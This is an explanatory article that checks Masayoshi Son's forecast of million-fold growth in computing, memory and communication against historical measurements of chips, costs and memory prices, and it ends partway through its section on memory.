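# The forecast that computing power, memory and communication will each improve a million-fold in thirty years, and what it means for AI

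## What is the million-fold forecast, and who makes it?

The million-fold forecast is the claim that computing power, memory and communication speed have each grown about a million-fold in the past thirty years and will do so again in the next thirty. Its best-known proponent is Masayoshi Son, founder and chief executive of SoftBank Group, a Japanese technology investment company. Son has presented versions of it since at least 2010, and he concludes from it that hardware on that scale will make artificial intelligence (AI) far more intelligent than any person.

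The hardware half of the idea is older than Son's slides. *The Revolution Yet to Happen* (1997), by the Microsoft researchers Bell and Gray, forecast the state of computing in 2047. According to the trade publication Tech Monitor, Bell put the growth of processor speed, storage capacity and transmission rates all at 60% a year. Over thirty years that comes to about 1.3 million-fold, so this is effectively the same forecast. (Tech Monitor equated the rate with 1,000 times per decade, but it is about 110 times.) Bell was more cautious about how long this growth would last, and thought it safe to predict only that computers would be 100,000 times more powerful after fifty years, which takes growth of 26% a year.

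### Transistors, memory, links and Moore's law

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. Its on and off states stand for the ones and zeros of binary numbers, and engineers wire transistors together into circuits that add, compare and store those numbers. A processor, or CPU (central processing unit), is a chip full of these circuits. It fetches instructions and data from memory, carries out the instructions and writes back the results. Memory holds the instructions and data. A network link carries data from one machine to another.

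Each of these parts has its own measure. Computing power usually means operations per second. AI systems mostly do arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, and one such operation per second is one FLOP/s. Memory capacity is measured in bytes. A byte is eight binary digits (bits), a gigabyte is a billion bytes, and a petabyte is a million gigabytes. A communication link has a bandwidth, the amount of data it can move, measured in bits per second. It also has a latency, the delay before the first piece of data arrives. Bandwidth can increase greatly with hardly any change in latency.

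Most forecasts about computing start from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, first proposed a doubling every year. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) expected as many as 65,000 components on a chip by 1975. He had extended a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Intel's *Moore's Law* records that a memory chip of 1975 had 65,536 transistors, close to his forecast.

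Moore then slowed the forecast down. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into three causes. Larger chips had contributed a factor of about 20, finer lines about 32, and cleverer design about 100, mostly by packing components into space that earlier chips had wasted. Moore saw room for only another factor of four from cleverer design. With that source nearly used up, he expected "a doubling every two years, rather than every year" by the end of the decade. His reasoning matters for any later extrapolation, because a smooth trend can have several causes and the trend alone doesn't show which is about to run out. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) treats the law as an observation about a long trend, not a law of nature.

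People often quote Moore's law with a doubling time of eighteen months. That number comes from David House, an Intel executive, who was predicting chip performance rather than transistor count. He expected performance to double every eighteen months because chips would have more transistors and faster ones, as Wikipedia's *Moore's law* explains.

The difference between doubling every eighteen months and doubling every two years becomes large over thirty years because growth compounds. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year multiplies by (1 + g)^T over T years. To rise a million-fold in thirty years, it must multiply by 1,000,000^(1/30), or 1.585, each year, which is growth of 58.5% a year. This is about the same as doubling every eighteen months, which gives twenty doublings in thirty years, or a 1,048,576-fold rise. Doubling every two years gives only fifteen doublings, or about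 33,000-fold, and doubling every three years gives about 1,000-fold.

The million-fold forecast matches House's rate for performance but is about thirty times higher than Moore's rate for transistor counts would give. The difference matters because Son's own processor figures are transistor counts.

### What Son has said since 2010

Son presented the forecast in Tokyo on June 25, 2010, after SoftBank's annual shareholders' meeting, in a two-hour, 133-slide talk that Quartz later described. His *SoftBank Next 30-Year Vision* (2010) compares 2010 with 2040 on three measures. It forecasts that memory will grow a million-fold, from 32 gigabytes to 32 petabytes, and that the number of transistors in a CPU will also grow a million-fold, from 3 billion to 3 quadrillion (3,000 trillion). It forecasts a three-million-fold increase in network speed, from 1 gigabit per second to 3 petabits per second,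 which is about 64% a year, or a doubling every 1.4 years.

Son also compared chips with the human brain, which he took to have about 30 billion cells. He predicted that a single chip would have more transistors than that in 2018 and 100,000 times as many by 2040. In SoftBank's written version of the talk, Son adds that he got the same answer when he did the calculation twenty years earlier, and that a shift of several years would be within the margin of error.

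At this stage, Son's thirty-year predictions were mostly about phones with near-unlimited storage, electronic textbooks, telemedicine and the disappearance of music CDs. He placed the machine that surpasses the human brain in his 300-year vision, and he expected it to require learning software as well as better transistors. He described a "brain computer" that would gather its own data and work out its own algorithms without a programmer. Sixteen years later, in *CEO Message* (2026), Son wrote that the brain computer is what people now call artificial superintelligence.

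By 2015 the two horizons had merged. SoftBank (2015) showed the same three transistor counts (3 billion in 2010, 30 billion in 2018, 3 quadrillion in 2040) under the heading of the singularity, which the slides define as the day computers exceed humans. A chart next to them gave intelligence quotients of 100 for the average person, 190 for Einstein, 205 for Leonardo da Vinci and 10,000 for artificial intelligence. The last number is hard to interpret because an IQ score describes where a person stands among other people. One standard deviation is 15 points, so 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the average, which no test could measure. The number is better read as a way of saying "far beyond us" than as a forecast.

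SoftBank (2016) reused the transistor figures in July 2016, in a Japanese presentation introducing its purchase of Arm, the British company whose processor designs are in most smartphones. SoftBank started with the chip that overtakes the brain, moved on to a future of connected devices, and then made the case for owning Arm.

Son took the argument to a larger audience in February 2017, at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. He predicted that a single chip would have an IQ of 10,000 by 2047, as Sabin reported in *There's a New Prediction for the Singularity*. He reasoned that brains and chips both use elements that switch on and off. The number of neurons in the brain has not changed for thousands of years, but Son expected a chip to have a million times more elements in thirty years, and he thought this would make it smarter than people. He was not worried about the exact number of neurons,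 which Sabin gives as 86 billion.

Press accounts of the Barcelona speech differ on the numbers. Total Telecom reports that the chip will have "30 times more" transistors in thirty years, which is almost certainly a mishearing of the million-fold claim. Pressman's *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (2017) reports an IQ 1,000 times the average person's, but a score of 10,000 would be 100 times the average. SoftBank's slides are the safer source for what Son forecast.

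Son gave the fullest statement of the forecast in Taipei on June 22, 2019. He told the audience that only three things had mattered in the information industry over the previous thirty years: CPU power, memory capacity and communication speed. He said each had improved a million-fold and would do so again in the next thirty years. Chan, in *G2 and Beyond*, also reports Son's conclusion that AI could be a million times smarter in thirty years than it was in 2019. Unlike in 2010, Son stated the million-fold growth of all three quantities as a fact about the past and applied the same multiplier to intelligence.

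The end date also moved, from 2040 in the 2010 version to 2047 in Barcelona and 2049 in Taipei. These dates are consistent if growth is steady, since any thirty-year period then gives the same multiple. But the shift makes the later versions harder to test, because the 2010 slides include starting and end values for each quantity and the reports of the Taipei speech include neither. On the 2010 schedule, steady growth would give about a 1,600-fold increase by 2026, so 32 gigabytes would have become about 50 terabytes (a terabyte is 1,000 gigabytes) and a chip would have nearly 5 trillion transistors.

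### Where the figures disagree

The growth rates below are calculated from the numbers on Son's 2010 slides. If the forecast were a single trend, they would be roughly equal.

| Quantity | From and to | Multiple | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, 2010–2040 | 32 gigabytes to 32 petabytes | 1 million | 58.5% | 1.5 years |
| Network speed, 2010–2040 | 1 gigabit to 3 petabits per second | 3 million | 64% | 1.4 years |
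| Transistors per chip, 2010–2018 | 3 billion to 30 billion | 10 | 33% | 2.4 years |
| Transistors per chip, 2018–2040 | 30 billion to 3 quadrillion | 100,000 | 69% | 1.3 years |
| Songs on a 30,000-yen handset, 2010–2040 | 6,400 to 500 billion | 78 million | 83% | 1.1 years |
| Calculations per dollar, past 100 years | (multiple only) | 3.5 quadrillion | 43% | 1.9 years |

The transistor counts are the most serious case. The number of transistors on a chip would have to grow by 33% a year until 2018 and then, for no stated reason, by 69% a year for the next twenty-two years. Steady million-fold growth would have taken the 3-billion-transistor chip past 30 billion in 2015 and to about 120 billion in 2018, while growth of 33% a year for the full thirty years gives only about a 5,600-fold increase. SoftBank's written version reasonably cites Moore's law for the 2018 date, since doubling every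 two years from 3 billion gives 48 billion in 2018. But the same law gives about 100 trillion in 2040, one thirtieth of Son's 3 quadrillion. So even if the 2018 prediction had come true exactly on time, it would have been poor evidence for the 2040 one.

The handset figures have a different problem. If 6,400 songs fill 32 gigabytes, each song takes 5 megabytes, and 32 petabytes would hold 6.4 billion songs, but Son promised 500 billion. The handset's other contents grow about as much, with newspapers going from 4 years' worth to 350 million years' worth (88 million-fold) and video from 4 hours to 30,000 years (about 66 million-fold), so the song figure was not an isolated misprint. Son must have used a different calculation for the handset, perhaps one that allowed for falling prices, but SoftBank's written version repeats the figures without an explanation.

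To support the forecast, Son presented figures showing calculations per second per 1,000 dollars rising 3.5 quadrillion-fold in a hundred years, from a mechanical calculating engine to the microprocessor. That averages 43% a year, which gives about 46,000-fold over thirty years, so the century-long average does not establish the million-fold rate. Growth may well have been faster in the later decades. Our World in Data cites a doubling of computing capacity every 1.5 years from 1975 to 2009, which is the million-fold rate.

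Son multiplied the number of transistors by 10^20 per century, out to 10^60 by 2300, which is exactly the million-fold rate continued for three hundred years. SoftBank's written version also gives this figure, but a few lines earlier it puts the ratio of transistors to brain cells in 2100 at one million. That lower figure would need growth of about 15% a year.

This means that "a million-fold in thirty years" is a round number Son applied to several different quantities without deriving it from any one of them, though none of this refutes the forecast.

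### Son's interests

Son describes SoftBank as a "strategic investment holding company", with Arm as a subsidiary and a stake in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. SoftBank holds 86.7% of the voting rights in Arm, according to its annual report, *ソフトバンクグループレポート 2026* (2026). Demand for chips and AI therefore raises the value of what Son owns, and he has openly tied the forecast to his deals. Right after comparing chips with brains in 2017, he told the Barcelona audience, "This is why I spent $32 billion to acquire" Arm, according to Fortune (2017). At the time, he was also raising money for the Vision Fund, a 100-billion-dollar investment fund. His appeals have since grown, and in July 2026 he estimated that AI needs almost 5 trillion dollars of investment a year, as Ono reported in *Those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward* (2026).

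We can't judge from Son's financial interest whether the growth rates are right. He has invested a great deal of SoftBank's money based on the forecast, so he probably believes it, but he could still be wrong. His interest is a good reason to test the claims against measurements by people who have nothing to sell.

Son also claimed less for the 2010 vision than its numbers suggest. "We are not futurists", he says in SoftBank's written version, explaining that the point was to carry out the vision rather than to predict the future accurately. It would be unfair to expect exact figures from a motivational talk for shareholders. The Taipei version can be held to a stricter standard, because whether three quantities grew roughly a million-fold in the past thirty years is a question of fact.

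### The argument in four premises

Son has not set the argument out step by step. To get from chips to superintelligence, it needs roughly these premises:

1. Computing power, memory capacity and communication speed each grew about a million-fold over the past thirty years.
2. Each will grow about a million-fold again over the next thirty.
3. The three gains work together, so that a whole computer improves about as much as its parts do.
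4. More hardware yields more intelligence, enough to carry machines far past the human level.

Whether the past growth is real depends on how one measures computing power. It can mean the number of transistors on a chip, the operations a chip performs per second, the operations a dollar buys, or the output of the world's largest machine. These measures grow at different rates, and the last can rise just because someone spends more money.

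The forecast is an extrapolation from past trends, and Moore's 1975 revision shows how an extrapolation can fail. The trend he revised was real and had lasted sixteen years, but he could already see that one of its causes was running out.

The three gains work together, which is easy to overlook because the forecast gives them all nearly the same number. Suppose a job takes one second of calculation and one second of moving data. If calculation becomes a million times faster and data movement only a thousand times faster, the whole job speeds up about 2,000 times, and most of the gain in calculation is of no use for that job.

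Son's argument depends most on the link from hardware to intelligence, which is also the step his talks support least. He defends it mainly by comparing the number of transistors with the number of brain cells. The stronger version of the claim, that machines will be "a million times smarter", requires intelligence to rise in proportion to hardware, on a scale that nobody has defined. Even if that is nonsense, machines could still become "smarter than people", since this requires only that enough hardware, with suitable software, gets a machine past the human level at some point.

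An error in the growth rate affects the forecast far more than an error in the starting point. Son was right not to worry much about the number of neurons, because if the brain has 86 billion rather than 30 billion, growth of 58.5% a year makes up the difference in a little over two years. Even a thirty-fold error in the starting point shifts the date by only about seven and a half years. But if the doubling time is two years instead of one and a half, a million-fold improvement takes forty years, and if it is three years, it takes sixty.

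## Has computing power grown a million-fold in thirty years?

Some measures of computing power have grown more than a million-fold since 1995, and others only about ten-fold. The table compares Intel's Pentium Pro, which went on sale in November 1995, with a Blackwell chip from Nvidia's GB200, which AI companies bought in large numbers in 2025. Both were near the top of the market. The Blackwell chip is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip first designed to draw images by doing many small calculations at once. AI needs the same kind of arithmetic. The last row compares the world's fastest supercomputers. A million-fold increase in thirty years requires growth of 58.5% a year.

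| Measure | About 1995 | About 2025 | Factor | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 5.5 million | 208 billion | 38,000 | 42% |
| Clock speed | 200 megahertz | about 2 gigahertz | 10 | 8% |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip, 32-bit | 200 million | 80 trillion | 400,000 | 54% |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip, 16-bit | 200 million | 2.5 quadrillion | 12.5 million | 72% |
| FLOP/s per dollar, 32-bit | 72,000 | 2.1 billion | 30,000 | 41% |
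| FLOP/s per dollar, 16-bit | 72,000 | 67 billion | 930,000 | 58% |
| FLOP/s per watt, 32-bit | 5.7 million | 67 billion | 12,000 | 37% |
| FLOP/s per watt, 16-bit | 5.7 million | 2.1 trillion | 360,000 | 53% |
| Fastest supercomputer, FLOP/s | 170 billion | 1.8 quintillion | 11 million | 71% |

The labels "32-bit" and "16-bit" give the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a modern chip can process more of them per second. The Pentium Pro did about one operation per clock tick whatever the length, so it has the same starting value in both rows. The dollar rows use inflation-adjusted prices of about $2,800 for the Pentium Pro and about $37,000 for the Blackwell chip. The Blackwell price is derived from figures that the research institute Epoch AI published in August 2026. The watt rows use 35 watts for the Pentium Pro and 1,200 watts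 for the Blackwell chip.

The newer chip is 12.5 million times as fast on 16-bit arithmetic. But it costs about 13 times as much and draws 34 times the power, so a buyer with a fixed budget or a fixed electricity supply gains much less. Price-performance is probably the fairest measure of Son's premise, because a chip can get faster by becoming bigger, hotter and more expensive. By that measure, the million-fold claim is almost exactly right for 16-bit numbers and about thirty times too high for 32-bit numbers.

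The comparison also favors the forecast, because the Pentium Pro was a general-purpose processor, while the Blackwell chip gets near its peak only on large batches of nearly identical arithmetic. AI computation consists mostly of such batches, but a program that must run its steps one after another has gained far less.

Transistor counts have followed Moore's law closely, although the 208 billion transistors of a Blackwell chip sit on two pieces of silicon joined together. Steady million-fold growth from Son's 3 billion transistors in 2010 would have required 3 trillion by 2025, about fourteen times as many. (Cerebras, an American company, sells a processor with 4 trillion transistors, but it fills most of a silicon wafer, which normally yields dozens of large chips.)

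The speed of the fastest supercomputer is the measure that has most clearly grown more than a million-fold. Japan's Numerical Wind Tunnel was the fastest in 1995. TOP500's *HPCG* (2025) lists El Capitan, in California, at 1,809 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is a quadrillion FLOP/s), and by June 2026 a Chinese machine, LineShine, had overtaken it at 2,198 petaflop/s, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). The Japanese machine had 140 processor cores, according to Hatfield's *Supercomputer trend data* (2019), and El Capitan has 11.3 million. Each core is therefore only about 130 times as fast, and the rest of the growth came from adding cores, partly by buying more chips.

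### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A processor works in steps timed by a clock, and for decades the easiest way to make it faster was to speed up the clock. Desktop processors went from 200 megahertz in 1995 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. In the twenty years since, the fastest have reached only about 6 gigahertz.

The earlier gains depended on a relationship now called Dennard scaling. In 1974 Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how to shrink a transistor without making the chip run hotter. The power a transistor uses is roughly

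power = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to raise its voltage), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. Suppose every dimension and the voltage shrink by a factor of 1.4. Each transistor now takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip. C falls by 1.4 and V² by 2, while the transistor can switch 1.4 times as often. Its power therefore halves. With twice as many transistors at half the power each, a square millimetre of chip gives off the same heat as before, but it can do up to 2.8 times as much switching.

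Chip makers never followed this recipe exactly. They kept the voltage at 5 volts until the 1990s and raised clock speeds faster than smaller transistors alone would have allowed, partly by splitting each instruction into more, shorter steps. Power per unit area rose more than 32-fold between Intel's 80386 of 1985 and the chips of 2005, so the industry had used up much of its room for extra heat before the scaling itself failed.

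Dennard scaling failed because voltage could not keep falling. A transistor never switches off completely, and the current that leaks through it grows exponentially as designers lower the voltage at which it turns on. This effect depends on temperature, so making the transistor smaller doesn't help. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) puts the practical floor near 1 volt. It also reports that the insulating layer under the transistor's gate, the part that controls the switch, leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick. Chip makers redesigned that layer with new materials in 2007, but clock speeds did not return to their old rate of growth. If the voltage stays fixed, shrinking transistors 1.4-fold and running the clock 1.4-fold faster doubles the heat from each square millimetre.

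Shape of Code dates the end to 2007, while Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, put it around 2004. The exact year matters little. Transistors kept getting smaller afterwards, but designers could no longer make all of them switch faster.

Chipmakers used the additional transistors to build more cores, which are separate processors on the same chip. A slower core can run at a lower voltage, so two cores at 80% of the original clock speed and voltage use about as much power as one at full speed (2 × 0.8³ ≈ 1.02). Together they can do 1.6 times the work, if the software can divide it between them. Rupp's *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* shows that transistor counts were still growing exponentially more than a decade after clock speeds levelled off, with the new transistors going into more cores.

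GPUs take this much further, and they also use less energy to manage each calculation. An ordinary processor has to fetch an instruction, decode it and find the data before it can add two numbers. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally (2023), reports that adding two 16-bit whole numbers takes 32 femtojoules, but that a complex processor uses about 250 picojoules to handle the instruction, nearly 8,000 times as much. Nvidia therefore added tensor cores, specialised units that multiply whole blocks of numbers in response to one instruction. Neural networks consist largely of such multiplications.

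### The cost of computing since the nineteenth century

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist Nordhaus (2007) tracked the cost of calculation from clerks with pencils to the personal computers of 2006. He set the speed of a person calculating by hand at one, which means adding two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplying them in eighty. He measured early machines by the time they took to add, later ones by formulas that combined several operations, and modern ones by standard test programs, then linked these measures into one series covering 253 devices. He calculated cost by spreading each machine's price over its working life and adding running costs.

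A calculation became about seven trillion times cheaper, after inflation. Little of this happened before the Second World War, when the best mechanical calculators were perhaps ten times as productive as a skilled clerk. Growth accelerated around 1945 and has averaged about 57% a year since. (Nordhaus gives this as 45%, because he uses logarithmic rates.) That average compounds to about 730,000-fold over thirty years.

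The rate of progress varied widely around this average. It was fastest in 1945–1955 and 1985–1995, and slowest in the 1970s, at about 25% a year. Nordhaus could not explain that slowdown. After 1980, computing per dollar grew by about 90% a year, so its growth over the thirty years up to 2006 was easily more than a million-fold. When Son looked back in 2010, he had good reason to think that computing had improved this much.

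Small errors could add up in a series that joins so many different tests over a factor of a trillion. Nordhaus checked for this by timing a 1.7-gigahertz Dell computer on 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The test showed that it was 470 billion times as powerful as a person with a pencil, surprisingly close to the linked series' figure of 410 billion. The figures for machines before 1945 are much less reliable, but they matter little for the thirty-year question.

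Coyle and Hampton extended the work to 2022 for CPUs, using test scores from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation and launch prices. Their average for computing per dollar, converted to ordinary annual rates, grew by 57% a year from 2000 to 2005, 23% a year from 2005 to 2015, and only 3% a year from 2015 to 2022. The cost of computing on CPUs fell about a hundred-fold over those twenty-two years. At a steady rate of a million-fold in thirty years, it would have fallen about 25,000-fold.

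The slowdown was much worse for single tasks. Coyle and Hampton distinguish the time a computer needs for one task from the number of tasks it can complete in a given time, which benefits from extra cores. Measured by the number of tasks completed, the cost of computing fell almost a thousand-fold from 2000 to 2022, but measured by the time needed for one task, it fell only a little more than ten-fold. For single tasks involving numbers with a decimal point, the cost rose after 2015. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and chip shortages during the pandemic may have contributed, though the slowdown started before the pandemic. Their sample consists mostly of servers, so it may not describe phones or home computers well.

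GPUs improved faster, with 32-bit performance per dollar growing by about 39% a year until 2015 and by 21% a year from then until 2022. But even 39% a year would give only about a 19,000-fold increase in thirty years.

### Epoch AI's estimates for machine-learning chips

CPU prices are of little use for judging modern AI, which runs mostly on GPUs and similar chips. In a study for Epoch AI, *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman (2024) found that the speed of such chips at 16-bit arithmetic rose by 36% a year. A doubling every 2.3 years comes to about 8,000-fold over thirty years, far below a million-fold. Rahman attributes the growth to more transistors, better manufacturing and designs specialised for AI, and notes that number formats optimised for machine learning brought further gains.

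Epoch AI's newer estimate is higher, at 49% a year. It measures price-performance, the computing power buyers got for their money, from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. At that rate, price-performance would double every 1.7 years and grow about 160,000-fold in thirty years. The two estimates don't contradict each other, because they measure different things over different periods.

For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the performance of all the AI chips sold and divides by the total spent on them, in 2025 dollars:

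performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip i × units sold) / Σ (price of chip i × units sold)

A chip that few people buy therefore hardly affects the result. Performance is measured as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a new chip that does twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long performs the same by this measure. The 49% rate is more impressive than it first appears because it excludes this most obvious gain from shortening numbers.

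Average performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then began roughly doubling every year. Chips don't improve after they are made, so the average moves mainly when buyers switch to a new model. In the second quarter of 2024, about 70% of spending went to Nvidia's H100 and H200, which had already dominated sales in 2023. About the only improvement over that period was a drop in their price from $30,000 to $28,000. By the end of 2025, nearly 80% of spending went to Blackwell chips, which offered about twice the performance per dollar.

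The average also changes for reasons unrelated to engineering. In the last quarter of 2024, buyers spent $4 billion on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export rules for China. The H20 offered about a third of an H100's performance per dollar.

Three years of data with one big jump are a weak basis for a thirty-year rate. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 36% to 66% a year, which compounds over thirty years to between 10,000-fold and 4 million-fold, a range that includes a million-fold. The estimate also depends on the method. The 49% comes from fitting a line through all twelve quarters, but performance per dollar rose only 2.5-fold from the first quarter to the last. That is about 40% a year, which would compound to about 25,000-fold.

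A longer comparison supports the higher figure. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, which also works out at 49% a year. This is only one pair of chips from one company, but it suggests that the recent jump did not just reflect an unusually good period.

All of these numbers are based on peak speeds from data sheets, and real programs often run well below them. Epoch AI also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay their manufacturers, which is less than the chips would cost on the open market. The prices don't include electricity or cooling.

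The table compounds each rate for thirty years, to make the rates comparable. It isn't a set of forecasts.

| Series | Period | Growth per year | Factor after thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, computing per dollar | 1945–1980 | 45% | 66,000 |
| Nordhaus, computing per dollar | 1980–2006 | 90% | 220 million |
| Coyle and Hampton, CPUs per dollar | 2005–2015 | 23% | 500 |
| Coyle and Hampton, CPUs per dollar | 2015–2022 | 3% | 2.6 |
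| Coyle and Hampton, GPUs per dollar, 32-bit | 2015–2022 | 21% | 280 |
| Rahman, speed per AI chip, 16-bit | to 2024 | 36% | 8,000 |
| Epoch AI, AI chips per dollar | 2023–2025 | 49% | 160,000 |

### How Nvidia got a thousand-fold gain in ten years

Nvidia has reported much faster growth than any of the recent series in the table. Dally compared its 2012 K20X chip with the H100 on inference, which means running an AI model that has already been trained. Operations per second had risen from 3.94 trillion to 4,000 trillion, about a thousand-fold. The million-fold forecast requires only a hundred-fold increase per decade.

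Dally split the gain into four factors, which multiply to a thousand:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | about 16 |
| Richer instructions | about 12.5 |
| Smaller transistors (from a 28-nanometre to a 5-nanometre process) | about 2.5 |
| Sparsity | about 2 |

Shorter numbers helped most. The K20X used 32-bit numbers, and the H100 can use 8-bit ones. To multiply two numbers by hand, you multiply every digit of one by every digit of the other, and a circuit does much the same. Numbers a quarter as long therefore need only a sixteenth of the work, so the gain was sixteen-fold rather than four-fold. In Dally's figures, multiplying 8-bit whole numbers takes about a fifteenth of the energy and about a twelfth of the chip area needed for 32-bit ones.

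Instructions that each do more arithmetic reduce the overhead described above. Fetching and decoding an instruction that does just one multiplication and one addition takes twenty times as much energy as the arithmetic. For later instructions that multiply whole blocks of 8-bit numbers, this overhead falls to 16% of the energy used for the arithmetic.

Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Developers set two of every four weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training) to zero, and the chip skips the multiplications that use them. In theory this doubles the speed, but only for networks that still work well with half their weights set to zero.

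Dally's total counts a 32-bit operation in 2012 and an 8-bit operation in 2023 as equal. Epoch AI's measure multiplies the number of operations by the length of the numbers in bits. By that measure, and without sparsity, the H100 outperforms the 2012 chip by a factor of about 127. That is still growth of 62% a year, slightly above the million-fold rate, although the H100 uses about three times as much power.

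The split between the four causes is less certain than the total. The Next Platform (2023), reporting an earlier talk by Dally, credited shorter numbers with only a factor of four and the design of the chip with a hundred. It seems to have counted only the reduction in length under shorter numbers and put the saving in circuitry under design. Smaller transistors also made some of the other gains possible, which the factor of 2.5 credited to them leaves out. The H100 has about 80 billion transistors and the K20X about 7 billion, and Nvidia could hardly have fitted the tensor cores onto the chip without the additional ones. Still, Dally's breakdown shows that shrinking transistors directly adds much less speed now than it did in the days of Dennard scaling.

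### Why numbers can't keep getting shorter

In the decade that Dally describes, shortening numbers from 32 bits to 8 gave a sixteen-fold gain. Repeating that gain in the next decade would mean cutting the length to a quarter again, to 2 bits. The decade after that would require half a bit, which is impossible because a number needs at least one bit.

Rounding errors become a problem well before formats shrink to one bit. An 8-bit format can represent 256 values, a 4-bit format 16 and a 2-bit format only four. Each weight has to be rounded to the nearest available value, so the errors grow as the number of values falls. With ordinary 4-bit whole numbers, the error can be as large as 33% of the value. The Next Platform reported Dally's warning that in simply going from 8 bits to 4, "our accuracy will drop precipitously".

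Engineers have found ways to partly overcome this problem. They can give each small group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale, so that the sixteen available values cover the range the group actually uses. They can also cut off a few extreme values to represent the rest more accurately. Or they can space the values logarithmically, which reduces the worst 4-bit error from 33% to 9%. An Nvidia test chip using 4-bit numbers with group scales performed 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, about ten times as many as the H100, with negligible loss of accuracy on the language model BERT.

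Nvidia's Blackwell chips already do 4-bit arithmetic, which halves the length of the numbers once more since the H100. Only two more halvings are possible before reaching one bit. Even if networks could tolerate such crude numbers, the circuits that add up the results need longer numbers, and the scale factors also take up space.

Richer instructions can provide little more of the saving that Dally counted, because removing the remaining 16% overhead entirely would save only about a seventh of the energy. Sparsity could provide more if networks can work with more zeros. Merritt reports in *Heeding Huang's Law* that Dally expects rapid gains to continue through simpler numbers, more sparsity and better memory and communication circuits. He may well be right about the next few chips, but a thirty-year forecast would need several more sets of improvements as large as these, and nobody has yet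 identified where they would come from.

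## Has memory grown a million-fold in thirty years?

Memory per dollar grew about a million-fold in thirty years, but mostly in periods that are now over. Growth slowed sharply around 2010 for both DRAM, the main working memory of computers, and magnetic disks. The delay before data arrives has hardly improved.

Growth in "memory" can mean more capacity per device (the number of bytes one chip or drive holds), more capacity per dollar, higher bandwidth or lower latency. Of these, Son's 2010 slides forecast only capacity per device.

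The table gives prices per gigabyte in the dollars of the time, but the factors for capacity per dollar are adjusted for inflation. The rows for SRAM and bandwidth compare the Pentium Pro of 1995 with the Blackwell chip of 2025.

| Measure | Start | End | Factor | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM cache beside a processor | 256 kilobytes (1995) | 126 megabytes (2025) | 500 | 23% |
| DRAM per chip | 16 megabits (1995) | 32 gigabits (2025) | 2,000 | 29% |
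| DRAM per dollar | $3.5 million (1982) | $5 (2012) | 1.7 million | 61% |
| DRAM per dollar | $31,000 (1995) | $1.57 (2025) | 42,000 | 43% |
| Flash per drive | 20 megabytes (1991) | 100 terabytes (2021) | 5 million | 67% |
| Flash per dollar | $50,000 (1991) | $0.10 (2021) | 1 million | 58% |
| Disk capacity per drive | 9 gigabytes (1995) | 36 terabytes (2025) | 4,000 | 32% |
| Disk capacity per dollar | $300,000 (1981) | $0.10 (2010) | 7 million | 72% |
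| Disk capacity per dollar | $1,000 (1994) | $0.015 (2024) | 140,000 | 48% |
| Bandwidth between processor and memory | 530 megabytes per second (1995) | 8 terabytes per second (2025) | 15,000 | 38% |
| DRAM latency | 70 nanoseconds (1995) | 28 nanoseconds (2022) | 2.5 | 3.5% |
| Disk latency, half a turn | 4.2 milliseconds (1995) | 4.2 milliseconds (2025) | 1 | 0% |

Flash per dollar comes closest to exactly a million-fold. For DRAM and disks, the answer depends on which thirty years one picks.

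### How each kind of memory stores a bit

SRAM (static random-access memory) sits on the processor chip. Each bit usually takes six transistors, wired in a loop that keeps its state as long as the power is on. It is very fast but takes up a lot of room. Tam, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Memory Wall for AI Chip with a New Dimension*, give the size of an SRAM cell as 140 F², where F is the width of the smallest feature a factory can make. A DRAM cell takes only 6 to 12 F², so 12 to 23 DRAM cells fit in the space of one SRAM cell, but reading or writing one takes 50 to 90 times as long.

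Two chip companies, Cerebras and Groq, tried to avoid using DRAM by filling large chips with SRAM. Language models soon became too large to fit in the SRAM, and both companies had to add external DRAM, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026).

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor, which one transistor connects to the rest of the chip. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to read and rewrite every cell many times a second. Flash memory also stores charge, but traps it behind an insulator, where it stays for years without power. A flash cell can store several bits by holding one of several levels of charge, but each rewrite wears it out a little. A magnetic disk stores each bit by magnetizing a small patch of its surface in one of two directions. An arm moves a read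 head across the spinning disk to reach the right patch.

### DRAM prices

John McCallum, a retired computer science professor, compiled the longest record of memory prices from cheap offers in magazine advertisements and later in online shops. DRAM fell from $3.52 million per gigabyte in January 1982 to $5 in February 2012. The price fell 700,000-fold, or about 1.7 million-fold after inflation, so Son's claim about the past was right for DRAM per dollar when he made it in 2010.

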